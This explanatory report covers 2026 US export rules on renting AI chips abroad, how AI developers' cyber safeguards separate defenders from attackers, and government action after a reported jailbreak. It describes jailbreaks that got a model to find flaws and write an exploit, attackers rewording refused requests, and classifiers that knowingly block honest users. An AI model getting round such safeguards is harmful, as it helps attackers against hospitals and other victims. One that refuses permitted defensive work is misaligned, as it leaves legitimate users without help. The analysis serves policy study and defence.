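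Chip licences still place some restrictions on weights. Fenwick describes conditions for selling certain AI chips to China that require the exporter to verify that neither the buyer nor anyone renting computing from the buyer will pass on weights trained on those chips to users BIS has not been told about. The condition applies to weights of any size, but only if they were trained on chips sold under these terms.

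### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

By 2026, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, a well-known gap in the controls. According to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose rapidly in the ranking of importers of these chips as the controls on China tightened. Some of the chips were probably smuggled on to China, but many were in data centres that sold computing to Chinese customers.

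BIS released a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, for public inspection on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing in third countries. Its announcement says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

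The main provision, section 744.24, controls chips and servers by end use. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The data centre can be in any foreign country.

Suppose a data centre in Japan wants to buy more Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Its customers are a bank, a hospital group and a Singapore start-up that has a Chinese parent and rents 800 H100s. The control applies to the start-up because its parent is Chinese, even though the start-up is in Singapore. The 800 chips it rents have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 12.7 million, so the seller needs a licence to supply the new H100s.

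The seller is supposed to find this out before the sale by getting the checks that the data centre runs on its customers, including checks on who owns each one. If the data centre won't or can't supply them, BIS presumes the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the seller must also consider indirect access, for example whether a Japanese customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one.

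A data centre's duties continue after the chips arrive. If the start-up rented nothing at first but took over the bank's chips a year later, the change would count as a "transfer" needing authorisation, even though no chip had moved. The data centre would need the licence even if it had bought the chips second-hand and played no part in the original export. WilmerHale notes that American-run data centres abroad get no exemption.

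Splitting the work between buildings doesn't avoid the threshold if the data centres are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance workloads as a single pool. A digital connection is enough to link them. The definition seems to allow a customer to rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, although that would be inconvenient for training a large model, which needs its chips to exchange data constantly.

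One exception depends on what the chips are used for. Exporters need no licence under section 744.24 if the Chinese customer uses the computing only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content for an online shop or social network. The system must not generate text, images or software. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says that anyone using the exception must report to BIS the customer's name, the TPP provided and the checks performed. Those checks may not reveal what the chips are running, because many cloud providers cannot see inside customers' programs and detecting the use technically is much harder than collecting a declaration.

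A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. They bring the number of countries covered to about 45. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports on what it has shipped. A Brazilian hospital group may therefore need a licence for a single server that an American-owned competitor could buy without one. The rule distinguishes between them by ownership, which it treats as evidence about the risk of diversion, even if both would use the server in the same way.

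The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, so US export controls no longer have a list entry specifically for model weights.

### What 12 million TPP means

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on, in bits. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

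1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Using 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones makes little difference to the result, because the chip does about half as many operations a second. Without the multiplication by bit length, the same chip would seem twice as powerful when it worked with the less precise numbers.

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96,

so 757 H100s stay under the threshold and 758 exceed it. News reports rounded this to about 750. The National Law Review works out the figures for other hardware too:

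| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer in most countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is less than half of that, although it limits access to computing rather than shipments.

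A cluster of 758 H100s is also far smaller than a company would need to train a leading model. Even at full 8-bit speed, it would take about two years to perform 10^26 operations, the old threshold for weights, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. It is better suited to fine-tuning, training smaller models or running finished ones for many users. Setting the threshold this low makes some sense if BIS is worried about all these activities, but it also catches much more ordinary business.

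TPP is a rate, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s in a large data centre for five years stays below it, but one that rents 800 for a week goes over, even though the first company gets more than 200 times as much computing. TPP is also based on the manufacturer's figures for peak speed and leaves out memory. The H200 has considerably more memory than the H100, which helps it run large models, but both have the same TPP.

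Except for recommender systems, the threshold is the same number of chips whatever the customer uses them for, so a Chinese games studio and a Chinese weapons laboratory reach it at the same point. BIS can treat the two differently when it considers a licence application, but it has published no detailed criteria for doing so. The threshold may therefore work reasonably well for deciding which cases officials should look at, but it would be a poor way to decide which ones are harmful.

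Section 744.24 also does not apply to chips installed in an American data centre, because under the Export Administration Regulations they have not been exported. As the National Law Review points out, the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing inside the United States, even if it uses more than 12 million TPP.

### Had renting ever been an export?

The main legal objection is that BIS had told companies for years that renting out computing was not an export. In a letter answering a company's questions, BIS (2009) said that a provider of computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The service was therefore outside the Export Administration Regulations, and the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS (2014) repeated this position when a company asked about cloud software that customers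 use without downloading it.

WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the agency power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. If BIS needed it, it is unclear whether the agency could adopt every part of the new rule without it.

BIS answers that it is controlling the hardware. Section 744.24 covers the export of chips and any later change in their use, and BIS has long had the power to set conditions on the use of exported goods. The 2009 letter supports this argument more than the argument's critics acknowledge. BIS said there that limits on who could use an exported computer still applied when the owner used it to provide a service that the regulations did not cover. It made an exception for systems in which customers used many machines at once and nobody could tell which ones. Under the 2026 rule, such pooling has the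 opposite effect, because BIS now adds the linked machines together.

The letter was also more limited than the sentence people usually quote from it suggests. BIS warned that, in certain circumstances, providers still needed a licence if they knew their service would directly help someone make missiles or chemical or biological weapons, and that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company that asked had described customers storing data and running programs that it couldn't see, and had not asked about renting out hundreds of AI chips to a company barred from buying them.

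BIS's second argument concerns past exports and is much weaker. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another D:5 country. BIS now says that this always covered chips sent to a data centre elsewhere if such a company remotely used more than half of the total computing. On this reading, some data-centre operators who thought they were complying have been involved in violations for three years.

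The two controls cover different arrangements. If a Chinese company rents 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre, it uses under 5 million TPP, well below the new threshold. But it has 75% of the computing power, so the export of those chips would have needed a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. If it rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data centre, it has only 10% of the computing power but nearly 16 million TPP, so the new control applies and the older one doesn't.

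The words "for an entity" can mean what BIS says they mean, since a person can build something for a customer who never owns it. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and the 2009 advice suggested that renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "contestable". According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, BIS issued guidance in 2025 that extended other end-use controls to certain providers of rented computing. This gave companies some warning, but too late for any that had signed contracts in 2024.

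BIS urges companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. A data centre that reports itself accepts BIS's interpretation, which it might have been able to challenge. If it stays silent, it risks a heavier penalty should BIS's view prevail.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese or other covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips. BIS will decide each application individually. Legal 500 points out that the rule leaves unclear what happens to data centres whose applications are still pending on that date.

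## Can safeguards tell a defender's request from an attacker's?

Export licences can limit who gets advanced chips, but the company that runs an AI model has to decide how to handle each request. Suppose someone uploads a hospital scheduling program and asks the model to find a flaw and write an exploit to prove it. The sender might work for the company that sells the program or for a gang that extorts hospitals, and the model usually has to answer or refuse within seconds.

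### What a safeguard has to go on

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping people cause harm. It can draw on the request, any code that comes with it, the model's answer and the account's earlier activity, but it has no access to the sender's intentions. A penetration test differs from an attack in that the tester owns the target or has permission to test it, and a safeguard rarely has reliable evidence of either.

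Users can state their purpose, but an attacker can claim to be testing his own system. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide from the AI security firm Irregular, concludes that any policy will refuse some legitimate users (false positives) and help some malicious ones (false negatives).

Account history and timing help a little. Irregular suggests more caution with a new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques than with a user who has a long record of defensive research. It also says a developer might reasonably refuse exploits for newly announced flaws but allow them for old ones, which most owners should have patched. The wait could be long, because on the 30-day patching schedule the share of the hospitals' servers still vulnerable takes about 200 days to fall to 1%. Defenders also have the most use for a working exploit during that time, because they can check their patches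 with it.

### Training, classifiers and monitoring

Developers usually begin with a written policy on what the model should refuse. They then train the model on examples based on that policy, some written by people and some generated by AI (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*). This method, called refusal training, leaves the model to decide whether to refuse a request.

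Many developers add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers in June 2026, when it released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive work. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

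Monitoring requests afterwards can reveal patterns that no single request shows, such as an account working through the stages of an attack over several days. But it cannot take back an answer the user has already read, and it requires the developer to keep records. Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, a policy that it says has real downsides with customers (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). A software maker, for example, might well hesitate to leave unpatched code on another company's computers for a month.

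Irregular also lists three options between simply answering and simply refusing: a developer can answer but monitor the user, answer only after checking who the user is, or refuse and keep watching. Identity checks come closest to showing whether the user has permission, but a verified penetration tester can still attack a system without its owner's consent.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers are trained to separate:

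| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
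| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits an activity when it helps attackers far more than defenders, or when the possible harm is very great. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of avoiding detection. For high-risk dual use, Anthropic says that legitimate work differs from harmful work in who does it and with what authorisation. The classifiers cannot check either, so they presumably block a hired penetration tester as well as a criminal gang. Fable 5's safeguards therefore identify a kind of work that both defenders and attackers do and block it for everyone, without really telling the two apart.

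Anthropic is more permissive with vulnerability research. It argues that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly, so it tries to block only the discoveries that other models could not make. This aim is sensible but hard for a classifier to achieve. A request to check the scheduling program reads the same whether the flaw inside is obvious or would take an expert months to find. The difference may appear only in the answer, and which discoveries should be blocked changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

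Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests it knows are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a user who gets slightly past the classifier is likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate users. The classifiers obstruct the work of two large groups of honest users: those whose requests fall in the margin, and security professionals whose work Anthropic blocks on purpose.

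### Why most flagged requests are innocent

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Imagine that a model receives a million security requests and 0.1% of them are malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 999,000 benign ones. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones:

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 malicious requests flagged

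999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950 benign requests flagged

Of the 50,940 flagged requests, 990 are malicious, which is about 2%. The other 98% come from people doing nothing wrong, and ten malicious requests still get through. These rates are assumptions chosen for the example, not measurements of any real model. Changing them shows which improvements matter:

| Malicious requests caught | Benign requests flagged | Total flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
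|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 50,940 | 1.9% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 50,949 | 2.0% |
| 99% | 1% | 10,980 | 9.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,989 | 49.8% |

Catching more attackers barely changes the share of flagged requests that come from attackers, while reducing false alarms raises it a lot. A wider safety margin lowers that share because it accepts more false alarms to miss fewer attackers.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If the user gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, 49,950 false alarms may be acceptable to stop 990 malicious requests. Closing accounts or calling the police on the same evidence would be indefensible. Human reviewers would need about 849 hours to read the flagged requests at one minute each, and they would often lack the same facts about permission that the classifier lacks.

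The averages also don't show which users are wrongly flagged. Someone who asks about firewall settings may never trigger a flag, while an honest penetration tester may trigger one many times a day. Repeated flags are therefore weaker evidence against an account than they seem. The 99% figure could also be too optimistic, because attackers can reword a refused request and a classifier may do worse against people trying to get past it.

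### Judging the content of a request

Linder and colleagues propose that developers stop relying on a request's topic or stated purpose. They asked three leading models to collect files from a company's cloud storage that were likely to contain login details, and then erase the logs. The models refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the task was identical. If a safeguard depends on the introduction, an attacker can easily get past it by lying.

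Their framework rates the technical content of a request on five dimensions. To show how it works, they compare two requests from earlier research. Both ask how to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Three standard schemes for classifying attacks put both requests in the same category, but the framework separates them:

| Dimension | What it measures | Windows computer | Cisco device |
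|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The likelihood and severity of harm if the user is malicious | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer supplies | Apprentice | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible | Negligible |
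| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

The first dimension also explains why requests about the same code should get different answers. Looking for common flaws in a private program does only a small part of an attacker's work. Writing exploits for those flaws does a meaningful part, and finding targets and running the exploits against them does nearly all of it.

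A developer then combines the ratings into a policy. Linder and colleagues leave the choice open because companies tolerate different amounts of risk. Their strictest example allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. That policy would refuse both requests in the table, including the Windows one that system administrators often need. Their other examples use all five dimensions, so a developer can consider how common a request is among honest users.

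With this approach, the developer considers what would happen if everyone who sent the request got an answer, rather than guessing whether one sender is honest. This is more manageable, but the software company and the extortion gang get the same response. Linder and colleagues suggest adding tiers of access for verified users, which would restore some information about who is asking.

Safeguards should probably give stated intent some weight. A claim of good intentions is weak evidence because anyone can make it, but a user who announces a plan to rob a hospital has given a good reason to refuse even a fairly harmless request. Responding differently to the two introductions is therefore a fault mainly when the innocent one gets the user something dangerous.

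The evidence for the framework is expert judgement and worked examples. Security practitioners wrote and rated the requests, then revised the dimensions when similar requests seemed to deserve different answers. They sometimes disagreed, for example over how much expertise a task required, and their ratings of how often honest users make a request depended on where they had worked. Linder and colleagues do not measure whether a policy built this way would stop more attacks or refuse fewer defenders in real use. A developer would also need a classifier to assign the ratings automatically, and it would make its own errors.

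The framework also rates each request separately, so it can miss an attack that someone has split into innocent-looking parts. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as an example. They recommend combining the framework with controls that track activity across many requests.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Reuters quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

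Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic's understanding was that the government had been told of only one potential jailbreak.

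At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The order required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It included deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

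Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to an order about foreigners by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the problem went beyond people who logged in directly. A company's internal software might send a foreign employee's work to Fable 5 without the employee knowing.

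The government gave more than one reason for the restrictions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. He seems to have named a danger without explaining why it was urgent. Two days later, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, which the official said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). CNAS likewise says that the order followed Anthropic's failure to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access. The administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner".

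There is a reasonable case for acting before anyone had settled how serious the jailbreak was. If it had unlocked Fable 5's full hacking ability, foreign intelligence services could have used it for as long as the model stayed online. Officials who did not trust Anthropic to act quickly would have had few milder options. But a restriction by nationality did not fit the danger well, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned safeguards on Fable 5 and Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

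Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying the same standard to its competitors would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Its relations with the government had broken down earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. That history makes it harder to tell how much of the order was about the jailbreak.

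The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used those powers before. Other experts pointed out that customers use these models remotely and that the regulations did not control remote access. In 2009, BIS had told companies much the same about rented computing.

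On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. This less protected model returned first because the government was willing to rely on who the users were. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 came back the next day, after an order that had lasted 18 days.

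### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same thing. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also gave the exploit task to eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and says that every one produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in getting its product back online.

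If the results are right, an attacker who used the jailbreak for those tasks gained nothing that an older model could not provide. The results do not show what else the technique might have unlocked. A method that reveals an easy flaw might also reveal a hard one, and testing only easy cases would not rule that out. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, but the only evidence for that, too, is Anthropic's own account.

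On 12 June, Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak was not universal, but a skilled team still got past some of the safeguards quickly.

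While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That rate covers one known technique, so it is not comparable to the 99% in the base-rate example, which covered all malicious requests. Anthropic also says the new classifier raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. If the company is right that the jailbreak revealed only routine defensive work, then the change made Fable 5 less useful to honest programmers and prevented very little harm, and its main benefit may have been to help end the dispute.

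The government's testing might have settled more of this, but the account of its result comes from Anthropic. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, the case for the original order looks weaker. The decision to lift the order is consistent with a favourable result, but it could equally reflect the negotiations.

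A month later, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of publicly documented attacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for the other two models. This outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are unusually strong, at least against known methods. It is of little use for judging the safeguards in June, because Fable 5 had a new classifier by the time of the tests, and it does not measure how many honest users the safeguards block. There is also a limit to what any one company can achieve, since an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try a less protected model.

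### Rating jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies already use for ordinary flaws.

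Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores combine into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

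Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw a model that attackers could easily replace, but it measures total danger poorly. If open models stay a few months behind closed ones, a jailbreak could drop several levels within a year while the hospitals' servers remain just as exposed.

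The scale also would not have resolved the June dispute by itself. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak gave no capability gain and would rate CJS-0, but an official who suspected that the technique could uncover harder flaws would have scored it higher. With the scale, both sides would at least have known which test to run. CNAS proposes that government bodies do this testing, with CAISI and the National Security Agency reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying the same task on other models. One of CNAS's four measures, absent from Anthropic's, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task by an agent.

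The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since taken up the idea in its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework also uses four measures, each scored from zero to three, and gives the most weight to capability gain. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware calls the two proposals strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the forum's version. The forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

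## Does giving defenders stronger models first work?

Safeguards on a public model cannot check who is asking, so they block hired penetration testers as well as attackers. A developer can avoid this by vetting people before they send any requests. If chosen defenders get a stronger or less restricted model first, they may be able to fix flaws in their systems before attackers have anything comparable. This strategy is usually called differential access.

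### Choosing who gets what

Proponents describe three approaches, which become stricter as models become more dangerous:

| Approach | When it suits | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, such as abilities that open models already have | Lets everyone use the model and helps important defenders adopt it, for example with subsidies |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Sorts users into tiers and unlocks more for those it trusts more |
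| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as giving a small gang the abilities of a state | Admits a few defenders, or runs the model on their behalf |

Some defenders should benefit even under the strictest approach. If nobody could use the model, defenders would be badly prepared when an attacker stole it or built a similar one.

To choose an approach, a developer first measures what the model can do. AISI's scale runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skills of a well-resourced state. The developer uses the model's highest score, so a model that rates 2 at writing malware and 5 at finding flaws counts as a 5. The developer also has to allow for fine-tuning and extra software tools that other people might add.

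The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing the flaws in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who could help. It judges each defender's maturity (how well the organisation can use the model and keep intruders away from it) and criticality (how much other people depend on the organisation). The maker of a phone operating system scores high on both. The developer chooses an approach and works out the logins, monitoring and support only after making these judgements.

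Choosing defenders by how critical they are often conflicts with choosing them by how mature their security is. A water company or rural hospital is critical but may have no security staff, and a thief who stole its login would also get access to the model. One suggestion is for a government to keep the model to itself and run simulated attacks on request. The hospital would receive a list of its weak points without using the model, but someone would still have to fix them.

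### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first scheme came close to denying access by default. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had no plans to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

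According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company admitted about 150 more organisations to the programme on 2 June, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

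In October, Anthropic moved closer to managed access. It merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams fewer restrictions on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The combined programme includes Mythos models and has three tiers. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks its own organisation or a client to test the defences.

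| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids | Penetration testing of those systems and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

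The checks get stricter with each tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires an individual to show a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or credit for a published flaw. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Permission separates a test from an attack, and this requirement addresses it more directly than any classifier can, but Anthropic sees only a promise to get permission.

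Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier.

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports nearly the same success rate, 67.6%, for the model without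 safeguards.

The safeguards did not hinder these attacks for an approved red team, so protection against misuse depends on the vetting beforehand and the monitoring afterwards. The results are more encouraging for Defense Access, which reduced the success rate to 8%. Anthropic warns that the safeguards will sometimes block permitted work, but all ten tasks were attacks, so the test didn't measure how often they obstruct someone analysing malware for a hospital.

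### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI started with a lighter check. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity verification, then added tiers for people who could give more evidence that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, Citi and Cisco among the participants and says OpenAI may limit what users can do where it keeps no record of their requests.

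OpenAI now offers trusted access under the name Daybreak and reviews every request. Individuals must be at least 18 and set up extra security on their accounts. Organisations describe their security abilities and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last criterion resembles criticality, because it favours someone who maintains widely used software over an equally honest person who protects one small office.

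### What defenders found, and what they fixed

Help Net Security reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical in severity.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports far fewer repairs, just over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the flaws. The true repair rate is probably higher, because the data come from only 33 reports and fewer than half of them gave a figure for patches. Anthropic believes the programme's real impact is at least five times greater than the totals suggest. That could be right, but the members who reported may be those with the most to report.

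Companies can quickly fix flaws in code they own. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Business customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product that uses a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software in the product's first three weeks.

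Open-source software depends on volunteers, and there the gap is clearer. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the counts for May on a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
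| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

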